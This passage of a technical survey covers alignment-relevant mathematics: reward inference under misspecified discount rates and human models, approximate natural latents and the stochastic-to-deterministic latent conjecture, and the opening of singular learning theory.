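K(γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) = K(γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + K(γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s′).

At a discount rate of γ₁, the first term on the right is harmless shaping, but the second is a real reward for reaching states with a high Φ. With discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99 and K = 1,000, the second term is 10Φ(s′), which is much larger than any original reward of about the same size as Φ.

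People whose rewards differ only in whether this term is added or subtracted behave identically at γ₂. As K grows, however, their rankings at γ₁ become almost opposite and the STARC distance between their rewards approaches 1. Any answer the learner gives must then be at least about 0.5 away from one of these rewards, which is where the threshold in the theorem comes from.

For a fixed K, the remainder vanishes as γ₁ approaches γ₂. In the example, the true reward favours accepting at any discount rate above 0.985. But if the person pays 989.5 for a return of 1,000, the offer is worth 0.5 at a rate of 0.99 and −0.5 at 0.989, so an error of 0.001 reverses the ranking. Convergence is therefore pointwise but not uniform over rewards. The limits K → ∞ and γ₁ → γ₂ also do not commute, and if K grows in proportion to 1/(γ₂ − γ₁), the remainder stays the same size.

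The theorem compares both rewards at a single discount rate. A learner that keeps planning with its own wrong rate does better in the original environment. In the example, it values the offer at 0.5, as the person does. This works for Boltzmann-rational people in general, because the observed probabilities determine how far each action falls short of the best one in its state. The learned reward at the assumed rate therefore has the same best actions as the true reward at the true rate. Other policies can be ranked differently, since the two rates weight later shortfalls differently, but this effect fades as the rates converge and does not depend on K. The danger is in treating the learned reward as a description of what the person wants that holds at any discount rate, and using it with a different one.

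### Errors in the transition model and the temperature

A slightly wrong model of the environment causes the same failure, through redistributing reward between outcomes instead of shaping. Suppose someone walking on an icy path slips on 1% of steps. Adding 99 to the reward for slipping and subtracting 1 from the reward for staying upright leaves the expected reward of a step unchanged. But if the learner assumes that people slip on 2% of steps, this change appears to add 1 to the expected reward of every step. If the learner assumes 1.01%, the change appears to add only 0.01, but making both adjustments 100 times larger brings this back to 1.

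Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible here either, even if the learner is wrong about only one action in one state. Letting rewards depend only on the state and the action does not rule out such examples, because shaping then adds the expected value of Φ in the next state, which still depends on the transition model.

By contrast, a wrong temperature never changes the inferred ranking of policies, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. If the person's temperature is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers half the true reward, and halving a reward does not change how it ranks policies. Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, a wrong temperature, or a wrong weight on entropy in the second model, is the only error that preserves the full ranking for every reward.

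A developer who only needs to identify the optimal policies can tolerate much more misspecification. If the discount rate and transition model are correct, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies from anyone who takes every action with positive probability and the best actions most often. This includes people whose temperature varies from state to state, for instance because they are careless when little is at stake.

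### Small errors in the observed policy

A model can also be misspecified because the person's policy differs from the model's in a small, unexplained way. Skalse and Abate call a model robust if such differences can cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They prove that a robust model must assign policies that are far apart to rewards that are far apart. No continuous model does this when the distance between rewards is measured with STARC and the distance between policies is Euclidean.

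People with very weak preferences behave almost identically whatever those preferences are. If one of two actions is worth 0.001 more than the other, a Boltzmann-rational person at temperature 1 chooses it with probability 0.50025. If the preference is reversed, the probability is 0.49975. An observer would need to see about 16 million choices for either probability to be two standard errors from one half.

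Excluding rewards whose total size is small does not help, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them arbitrarily large without changing the behaviour.

As in the earlier two-action example, choosing wrongly between two nearly tied actions loses little reward on the person's own scale, but the STARC distance does not depend on that scale. The distance is too severe if the person really is almost indifferent, but appropriate if they choose nearly at random because the decision is confusing. For example, someone who barely understands two medical treatments may choose each about half the time even though the outcome matters a great deal.

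### Experts who never make mistakes

This theorem does not apply to the optimality model, which is not continuous. More basically, the model fails to recover the ranking of policies even when it is exactly right. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, a finite environment has infinitely many rankings of policies but only finitely many ways to label actions as best or not best, so some different rankings produce the same behaviour. If three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, a perfectly rational person always takes the first, and would do the same if the second and third values were swapped.

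The reward therefore stops being identifiable when the person is perfectly rational. At any positive temperature, the learner can infer from the person's mistakes how much worse the other actions are, but at low temperatures some mistakes are extremely rare. In this example at T = 0.05, the person takes the second action 12% of the time and the third about once in 550 million choices. The learner recovers the ranking if the number of observations goes to infinity before the temperature goes to zero, but never recovers it if the limits are taken in the opposite order.

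### Restricting the rewards

Skalse and Abate point out that their negative results might not hold if the learner already knows something about the reward. In the example of the offer, suppose the learner knows that the return has an absolute value of at most 100 and that the offer's total value to the person is at least 0.5 in absolute value. A discount rate within 0.005 of the true one then always gives the right ranking. Similarly, uniform convergence holds in any fixed finite environment if the total size of the reward is capped and the part that remains after removing shaping and redistribution has a minimum size.

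Economists who study the same problem usually restrict the reward more directly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the common practice of fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero. If rewards depend only on states and actions, the observed policy and the assumed discount rate then determine a single reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that this reward can be found by solving a linear equation. The solution changes smoothly with the discount rate, so in a fixed finite environment the relative error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the rate.

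This guarantee holds only if the true reward obeys the restriction. In the example, receiving the return is the only action at the second step, so a learner that takes it as the reference action gives it a reward of zero. That leaves version B as the only answer, in which the person likes paying and does not care about the return. Version B is wrong, because the person would refuse to pay if the seller cancelled the return, yet paying would still be optimal under version B.

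Some restrictions on the reward make a wrong discount rate harmless for uninteresting reasons. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount rate may do no harm if the reward is known to be zero on all transitions but one, but the discount rate then has no effect on which policies are optimal.

### A weaker distance

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion when they measure error as the ordinary squared distance between the parameters of the two rewards. They prove that, when the data come from the person's policy, the expected error is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between that policy and the learner's model of it. Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values.

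For a single choice between two options whose rewards differ by at most 3, c is about 0.045 under the Boltzmann model at temperature 1. If the divergence is 0.0001 nats, the inferred difference in reward is within about 0.07 of the true one. The learner therefore gets every preference stronger than 0.07 right but may reverse weaker ones. This is compatible with the negative theorem about small changes in the policy, because that theorem depends on arbitrarily weak preferences.

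The bound requires c to be positive and the data to single out one reward, a condition that Hong and colleagues themselves call rather strong. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate it. The offer example also violates it unless the learner has outside information. A learner that knows the return is worth 100 infers −97.5 for the payment instead of −98.5, an error of about 1% that shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount rate. But at a discount rate of 0.98, the learned and true rewards still rank accepting and declining in opposite orders, so whether the inference counts as nearly right depends on which distance between rewards is used.

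Hong and colleagues also prove that, when actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a hypothetical person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state but whose reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, and they argue that such a case is unlikely in practice. In their experiments on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite similar evidence from Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors but that improving the model reduces them.

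### Average cases

A third reply is that a guarantee need not cover every reward. Suppose the rewards for paying and for the return are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99 then lead to different decisions about the offer with probability 0.16%, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rates. The reversals in the table are rare among such random rewards. They may be more common in practice, since a seller who knows what buyers are willing to pay has a reason to set prices just below that amount.

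Skalse and Abate show how to turn this idea into a guarantee. If the true reward belongs to some set with probability 95%, the learner always chooses from that set when it can, and the model is robust on that set, then the learned reward is close to the true one with probability at least 95%. Simple rewards might form such a set, in which case the guarantee depends on whether people's goals are simple by the learner's measure.

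### Choosing where to watch

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. A robotics laboratory, for example, could vary the weight or friction of the objects. Observing the expert in different environments reveals parts of the reward that a single environment leaves undetermined. After an initial phase, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

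Villin and colleagues extend this result to experts who do not quite fit the learner's model. The loss has an extra term proportional to the expert's loss under the true reward, and no amount of data removes it. A wrong temperature adds a loss that grows with the square of the relative error in the temperature. This is consistent with the earlier result that a wrong temperature is harmless, because Villin and colleagues score policies with an entropy bonus. The rescaled reward keeps the right ranking but makes the learner's policy too random or not random enough. Their framework excludes deterministic experts, and the constants in their bounds grow as the expert's temperature approaches zero.

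The bound does not help a learner with a wrong discount rate. Villin and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps with no discounting, and they require a single reward, close to the true one, to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. An expert who discounts at 0.99 can violate this condition. The offer is worth 0.5 to that expert if the return arrives after one step and −8.1 if it arrives after ten, so the expert accepts in the first case and refuses in the second. If waiting has no reward of its own, no undiscounted reward can explain both choices.

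The required closeness is also strict. With the 100 steps and inverse temperature of 20 used in the paper's experiments, the reward that explains the expert has to lie within about 0.000005 of the true one, where rewards have a size of up to 1. The main experiments use experts who fit the model exactly, so they do not show how the method performs outside that range.

Varying the environment can still help the learner infer the discount rate itself. Suppose the learner sees how often the person accepts the same offer when the return arrives after one, two and three steps. From these frequencies it can work out that the offer is worth 0.5, −0.49 and −1.47 respectively. Dividing the second drop in worth by the first gives the discount rate, 0.99. With choices this noisy, measuring the rate to within 0.005 would take about a million choices at each delay.

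This method relies on the person discounting by the same factor at every step. Many behavioural studies suggest that people instead discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop over short delays and a shallower one over long delays. A fourth delay would reveal this, because the ratio of successive drops would not be constant. Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem about discount rates has an analogue for hyperbolic discounting.

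## Natural latents: shared concepts when the conditions hold only approximately

A machine can use a reward that refers to healthy patients or clean kitchens only if its model of the world contains matching concepts. It may not, because two models can make the same predictions while dividing up the world differently. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain that another agent's model contains the first agent's concepts. They represent a concept as a *latent*, a variable that an agent infers rather than observes directly.

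The exact theorem assumes that both agents have the same beliefs about what they will observe, and that the concept satisfies two conditions perfectly. Real agents would at best meet these assumptions approximately. Small errors in the conditions do little harm, although for one version of the conditions, a first proof failed and establishing this took another year. A small difference in beliefs can do more damage, depending on how one compares the concepts.

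### Mediation and redundancy

The conditions use two measures of information, both in bits. H(A|B) is the average number of bits it takes to specify A to someone who knows B. I(A; B|C) is the number of bits about A that someone who knows C gains by learning B.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations, such as the two halves of an experiment. A latent Λ is *natural* if

I(X₁; X₂|Λ) = 0 and H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

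The condition on the left, *mediation*, means that once you know Λ, neither set of observations gives you any more information about the other. The condition on the right, *redundancy*, means that you can work out Λ from either set alone.

Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. Someone flips one of these coins 200 times, in two batches of 100. The kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent given the kind. It nearly satisfies redundancy, because each batch alone leaves an average uncertainty of 0.00006 bits about the kind. The latent's *errors* are therefore zero for mediation and 0.00006 bits for redundancy. Each error equals the KL divergence between the agent's distribution and a version of it altered to satisfy the condition exactly.

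Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that a latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. The intuition is that whatever X₁ and X₂ both contain has to pass through Λ. With errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (mediation error of Λ) + (the two redundancy errors of Λ′).

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree about the observations, and Alice's latent is the kind of coin. Any latent Bob uses to explain the connection between the two batches then leaves at most 0.00012 bits of uncertainty about the kind. Alice can therefore rely on a translation without knowing Bob's concepts. Only natural latents carry this guarantee, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

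The bound does not depend on how many observations are possible or how probable they are, so the theorem is uniformly continuous in the errors. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had a majority of heads, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

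The bias itself is a less satisfactory example. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* considers a die rolled 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and treats its bias as approximately natural "to reasonable precision". The qualification matters because, if a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, a second batch of flips adds about half a bit of information about the exact bias, however large the two equal batches are. (Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 bits.) This error disappears only at the recovery point, where the batches are infinite and each determines the bias exactly.

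Rounding the bias reduces the redundancy error, but the batches then share information about where the bias lies within the rounding interval. The discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* describes the same trade-off for dropping a latent's last, mostly random binary digits. Both errors become small together only if the possible biases are well separated, as they are at the mint.

### Why noise destroys exact latents

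Exact natural latents exist only in degenerate cases. Suppose one can take two values, a and b. Some values of X₁ imply a and some values of X₂ imply b, so those values of X₁ and X₂ can never occur together. An exact natural latent with more than one value therefore requires some combinations of observations to have probability zero. If every combination is possible, only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant satisfies mediation only if X₁ and X₂ are independent.

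*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives the example of two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners, where the intended latent is the room's contents. One percent noise in the feeds is enough to rule out an exact version of this latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates the problem to two older measures. The Gács–Körner common information is the most information that both observers can compute exactly, each from their own data. The Wyner common information is the least information a latent must contain to satisfy mediation. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal.

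For a fair random bit and a perfect copy of it, the Wyner and Gács–Körner measures are both 1 bit. If the copy is wrong 1% of the time, the Wyner measure falls only to 0.99 bits, but the Gács–Körner measure drops to zero, as it does for any error rate above zero. The approximate conditions avoid this jump. If the latent is the original bit, its only error is 0.081 bits in the redundancy condition, and this shrinks to zero as the copy's error rate does.

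### Two agents and a million-bit channel

The theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which the KL divergence between their beliefs is small but their natural latents contain substantially different information.

Someone sends a random message of a million bits, X₁, through a channel that outputs X₂. If the channel works, X₂ equals X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a separate random string. Alice is almost sure it works and Bob is almost sure it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 1/2⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

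| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the channel works | 1 − 1/2⁵⁰ | 1/2⁵⁰ |
| Latent | The message X₁ | A constant |
| Mediation error | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits |
| Larger redundancy error | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits | 0 |
| Information in the latent | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

Each error is a million bits times the 1/2⁵⁰ probability that the agent is wrong about the channel. The KL divergence is about 50 bits in either direction, because each agent assigns about 2⁵⁰ times less probability to what the other expects to see. With messages of N bits and a 1/2ᴹ probability of being wrong, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, the divergence is about M, and the latents differ by N bits. If M is 2 log₂ N, the errors shrink as 1/N while the gap between the latents grows exponentially in the divergence.

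One objection is that 50 bits is a large difference. Each agent is practically certain of something that the other considers practically impossible, and a single transmission would show who is right. Readers of the post argued that such agents live in different worlds, so we should expect them to have different concepts. One reader compared the 50 bits to a short scientific paper that decides between two theories of the brain and changes how its readers describe the subject.

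Making the disagreement rare can answer the objection. Suppose the channel is used on only one occasion in 50,000, and both ends show whether it is in use. The agents agree about everything else, so the divergence between their beliefs falls to 0.001 bits, and the errors fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits. Alice's latent now records whether the channel is in use and, if so, the message, while Bob's records only whether it is in use. The difference between the two latents still averages 20 bits.

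A different measure of the distance between the agents' beliefs would not help, since they disagree only about events with a total probability of 0.00002. For messages of a fixed length, the gap vanishes as use of the channel becomes rarer. But if the messages get longer first, the gap grows without bound, so convergence is pointwise but not uniform, and the two limits do not commute.

### Concepts that both agents can use

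Alice and Bob do share a concept, however. Let the latent be the message if X₁ equals X₂, and "failed" otherwise. This latent satisfies mediation almost perfectly for both agents. Someone who sees just one end of the channel is unsure only whether the message got through. In the original example, each redundancy error is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits for both Alice and Bob, about 20,000 times smaller than the errors in the table.

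Under Alice's distribution, the shared latent nearly always contains a message, while under Bob's it nearly always reads "failed". It therefore carries a million bits for Alice and almost none for Bob, which is why each can replace it with a simpler latent. The counterexample shows that agents with similar beliefs can choose natural latents with very different contents. It does not rule out a natural latent they could share, although nothing here guarantees that one exists in general.

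The shared latent also fits a reader's suggestion that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for a working channel and a broken one, with a probability for each, rather than look for one set of concepts to cover its whole mixture of beliefs. Alice and Bob would then have the same concepts and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

The post itself considers a latent that any agent can construct by *resampling*. Each agent draws a new X₁ from the distribution that X₂ implies and a new X₂ from the distribution that X₁ implies, and the latent consists of both draws. Alice's version usually contains the message and Bob's is usually noise, so the contents of the two versions still differ by about a million bits. But for a given value of the latent, the agents' predictions about the observations differ by only about 100 bits on average.

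A July 2024 addition to the post extends this to any pair of beliefs. The difference in predictions is at most the KL divergence between the beliefs times a factor that grows with the number of variables. With two variables, the chain rule for KL divergence gives a factor of 3. When the channel is rarely used, the predictions therefore differ by at most 0.003 bits, however long the messages are. So there is a uniform bound on how much the predictions supported by the agents' latents differ, but not on how much the amount of information in the latents differs.

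*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) studies which latents remain natural when an agent's probabilities change. It was motivated by the question of what the redness of a marker has in common with the redness of a car. Suppose an agent's beliefs are a mixture of several hypotheses, and slight changes to the weights leave the latent's errors unchanged to first order. Then each error under a hypothesis with weight α is at most 1/α times the corresponding error under the mixture.

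This guarantee is weak for hypotheses the agent considers very unlikely. For Alice's original latent and the hypothesis of a broken channel, 1/α is 2⁵⁰, and the bound on the redundancy error equals the actual error of a million bits. A stricter test requires small errors at every possible weight. Alice's and Bob's latents each fail it by up to a million bits, whereas the shared latent's largest error is 1 bit, which occurs when the two hypotheses are equally probable.

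### Random latents and the first proof

From here on, the agents' beliefs agree and only the conditions have errors. The redundancy condition has a weaker form,

I(Λ; X₂|X₁) = I(Λ; X₁|X₂) = 0,

which requires only that neither set of observations adds anything about Λ to what the other already reveals. Latents that satisfy mediation and this weaker condition are *stochastic* natural latents, and those in the original definition are *deterministic*. Suppose Alice attaches the result of a private coin toss to a deterministic natural latent. The result is still a stochastic natural latent, but it is no longer a deterministic one, because no observation reveals the toss.

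Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the translation theorem needs deterministic ones. In the exact case, discarding the random part of a stochastic natural latent leaves a deterministic one. Lorell and Wentworth conjectured that in the approximate case, a stochastic latent with small errors guarantees a deterministic latent with errors only a few times larger.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025, with a factor of about 9. The proof first replaces Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Once X₂ is known, X₁ gives no further information about Λ′, so one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. The proof then takes the best latents that satisfy this condition exactly and merges some of their values, without increasing any error, until the latents are functions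 of the observations.

The result depended on the replacement not making the other errors much worse. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Lorell and Wentworth had published shortly before, was supposed to guarantee this. Its argument first dilutes the latent, so that it takes its usual value with a small probability and is otherwise blank. Dilution multiplies every error by the same small number and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.

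For tiny errors, the argument replaced the KL divergence with a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the square roots of two distributions' probabilities, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The path from the new latent's distribution to one that satisfies the other redundancy condition has three legs, each at most √ε long in suitable units, where ε bounds the original errors. The distance between the two distributions is therefore at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

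### A ratio that does not go to one

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve the factor, and found a fatal flaw, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The KL divergence between P and Q is close to the Hellinger expression only if the ratio Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome that matters. Dilution brings two distributions close together in ordinary distance, but it multiplies the small probabilities in both by the same number, so their ratios don't change.

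If P gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that Q does, the KL divergence is about 2.2 times the Hellinger expression. If the ratio is a million, it is about 6.4 times as large. Making the outcome even rarer while keeping the ratio fixed does not change either figure, but the discrepancy grows without bound as the ratio increases.

The theorem itself is also false, and two fire alarms give a counterexample. With probability s both alarms sound, with probability s only the second sounds, and otherwise both are silent. Let Λ be whether the first alarm sounds. This latent satisfies mediation and one redundancy condition exactly. Its only error is the uncertainty about the first alarm given the second. That uncertainty is 1 bit when the second alarm sounds, which happens with probability 2s, and zero otherwise, so the error is 2s bits on average.

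We now replace Λ with Λ′, a draw based on the second alarm alone. Λ′ is "on" or "off" with equal probability when the second alarm sounds, and "off" when it is silent. If we know only that the first alarm is silent, the probability of "on" is about s/2, but if we also hear the second alarm, it rises to 1/2. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities grows without limit as s shrinks. The original error had no such term, because Λ was never "on" when the first alarm was silent. For small s, the new redundancy error is about (s/2)(log₂(1/s) + 0.44) bits.

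| s | Original error (bits) | New error (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 75 |

(The case in which only the first alarm sounds has probability zero here, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, but a sufficiently small positive probability barely changes the errors.)

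The new error goes to zero as s does, so continuity holds for this family of latents, but no fixed multiple of the original error bounds it. The ratio of the new error to the original grows slowly enough to escape notice in ordinary numerical tests. Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio just above 10, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the ratio has no upper limit, some using probabilities near 10⁻⁹⁰. Lorell and Wentworth had seen similar cases earlier and attributed them to numerical error. Gillen spent a day looking for numerical error before recomputing the case symbolically.

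The conjecture could still be true without this step. In the alarm example, Λ is a function of the first alarm, so a deterministic latent with an error of only 2s exists without resampling.

### The same step under another distance

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired the step at the end of October by changing how one measures errors. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between P and Q is

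½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where M is the average of P and Q. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two distributions produces a sample. The divergence is the amount of information that the sample gives about the coin, so it never exceeds 1 bit. It is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which makes an argument by successive legs valid.

Let a be the error of the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, b the other redundancy error and m the mediation error, all measured with this divergence. After resampling, the errors are at most

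0, (2√a + √b)² and (2√a + √m)².

None of them exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. If a, b and m all equal ε, the bound is 9ε, with the same factor of 9 that the failed proof gave for KL errors.

In the alarm example, the original Jensen–Shannon error is about 0.62s bits and the new one is about 0.56s bits. Their ratio is about 0.9 however rare the alarms are, whereas the ratio of the KL errors grows without limit. A reader of Lorell's post explained the contrast by pointing out that KL(P, Q) weights each outcome by its probability under P. It can therefore be small even if Q often produces outcomes that are very rare under P. Resampling makes those outcomes common, so they contribute fully to the new KL error, whereas they already contributed to the original Jensen–Shannon error.

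After the repair, the guarantee is weaker, because a small Jensen–Shannon error guarantees less than an equally small KL error. Suppose that on one occasion in a thousand, both sets of observations contain the same million-bit message, and the latent ignores it. Its mediation error is about 1,000 bits as a KL divergence but only 0.001 bits as a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The translation theorem bounds H(Λ′|Λ) by KL errors, so the repaired step cannot simply replace the old one. Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure throughout the theory. One reader argued for staying with the KL divergence because they expected minds to prefer models of the world that keep it low.

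Part of the step also holds with KL errors. Lorell and Wentworth proved that if one imposes the two redundancy conditions on a distribution one after the other, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the result is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. In the alarm example this divergence is about 1.72s bits, within the bound of 2s. Unlike in the failed theorem, the average uses the original probabilities instead of the resampled ones. Lorell found that the corresponding claim for arbitrary sets of conditions is false.

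### Searching for the true factor

Gillen and Harwood then looked for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that two simple kinds of deterministic latent are always available. A constant satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂). A copy of X₁ has only the error H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has only the error H(X₂|X₁). So there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most the smallest of these three quantities.

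For two fair bits that disagree with probability q, the best deterministic latent is the copy when q is below about 11% and the constant when q is above that. At the crossover, each has a total error of half a bit. The lowest achievable error varies continuously with q, but the best latent jumps from one bit of content to none, much as the best action jumps at a tie in Berge's theorem.

Two agents who estimate q at 10.9% and 11.1% have beliefs only 0.00003 bits apart, but their best deterministic latents, a copy and a constant respectively, differ by a full bit. This is consistent with the translation theorem because the constant's mediation error and the copy's redundancy error add up to about 1 bit.

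Stochastic latents can do better than deterministic ones near the crossover. In this family, Gillen and Harwood found that the best deterministic total was at most about 1.82 times the best stochastic total. Long searches over observations with three values each gave ratios of about 1.79. These results suggested that the conjecture was true with a factor close to 2, although the searches became unreliable when observations had more values, because the optimiser often got stuck.

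They hoped to prove it by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). A reader found a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k random bits that agree in their first k bits and are independent in the rest. The first k bits are an exact natural latent, so their error is zero, but each of the three quantities is k bits. Anyone trying to prove it therefore has to find latents that keep part of the observations and discard the rest.

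### The theorem of August 2026

In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture, using language models to write a proof in the proof checker Lean. For any two observations with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observations such that

I(X₁; X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂|Λ) + I(Λ; X₂|X₁) + I(Λ; X₁|X₂)].

The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observations have, so convergence is uniform. Lorell's first proof gave C = 1,771. Later Lean proofs lowered it to 698 and then to 96. Another Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, slightly above the largest ratios found in the numerical searches.

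The size of the constant C determines when the theorem is useful. Suppose the observations are two nearly identical bits. A constant latent has a total error of at most 1 bit, so with C = 1,771 the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic errors sum to less than about 0.0006 bits. With C = 96 the threshold is about 0.01 bits, and with C = 2 it would be half a bit. Lorell also expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to better explain why the theorem is true, since the existing proof is too convoluted to present in prose.

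A further Lean proof extends the result to any number of observations, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

### Holding one error fixed

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. Some researchers would have preferred a version that bounds them separately, in which some deterministic latent has a mediation error no larger than that of Λ and redundancy errors at most a constant times those of Λ. Claude Opus 5, a language model, disproved this version with a counterexample in which two fair bits disagree with probability q.

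Suppose the stochastic latent equals X₁ with probability λ and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is (1 − λ) × I(X₁; X₂), and its redundancy errors sum to λh, where h is H(X₁|X₂). A constant latent has a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂), which is slightly too large to meet the requirement.

Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that total at least h. The four possible pairs of bits form a square in which neighbours share one bit. If a latent distinguishes two neighbours, someone who sees only the shared bit cannot always tell which value the latent has, and this adds h/2 to the errors. Any division of the square into two or more parts separates at least two pairs of neighbours, so the total is at least h. This bound is 1/λ times the redundancy error of the stochastic latent, and 1/λ can be arbitrarily large.

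With q = 11% and λ = 0.01, the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.495 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that meets the requirement has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times as much. But if the requirement allows 0.005 bits of extra mediation error, the constant latent meets it with zero redundancy error. For any fixed allowance, the constant latent qualifies once λ is small enough. If the allowance goes to zero first, the ratio of the redundancy errors is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. Whether the separate version appears to hold therefore depends on the order of the limits.

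The stochastic latent has an advantage here because it can mix two deterministic latents, the copy and the constant, in any proportion. Its errors can therefore lie anywhere on the line between theirs, while a deterministic latent's errors must lie at one end or the other. Mixing gives no advantage in the summed version of this example, because the mixture's total error is a weighted average of the two deterministic latents' totals and so cannot be lower than both.

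The sum weights mediation and redundancy errors equally. If mediation errors count w times as much, the theorem still holds with a constant of at most C times the larger of w and 1/w. This bound becomes too large to be useful when one condition matters far more than the other. A single constant that works for all weights would be a stronger result. The counterexample does not rule it out, but the August proof covers only w = 1.

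## Singular learning theory: data, temperature and model size near a singular point

Two agents can make the same predictions using different concepts, just as two neural networks with the same architecture can make the same predictions using different parameters. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that this matters for alignment because two networks can fit their training data equally well by different mechanisms and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Testing them on data from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish them.

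Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, uses a number called the learning coefficient to predict which of the equally good settings a Bayesian learner favours. *Patterning* (2026) uses the coefficient to study which algorithm a network learns. Researchers also estimate it during training, where sudden jumps seem to mark when new internal structure forms. But the theory is exact only for Bayesian learners, and Levine calls it an open question whether gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, selects solutions in the same way. A low coefficient also does not imply that the favoured solution is the one the developers intended.

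Singular learning theory recovers a classical formula of statistics exactly when a model has no redundant parameters. Near a point where parameters become redundant, both the classical formula and its replacement can be inaccurate, depending on the amount of data, the posterior's temperature and the model's size.

### The learning coefficient and the classical formula

Let w be the d parameters of a model, and let K(w) be the KL divergence between the true process that generates the data and the model's predictions at w. Suppose for now that some w makes K zero. The model is *regular* if different parameters always give different predictions and K curves upwards in every direction around the true parameters. Otherwise it is *singular*. Neural networks are singular. For example, if the weight on a hidden unit's output is zero, the weights on its inputs can take any value without changing what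 the network computes.

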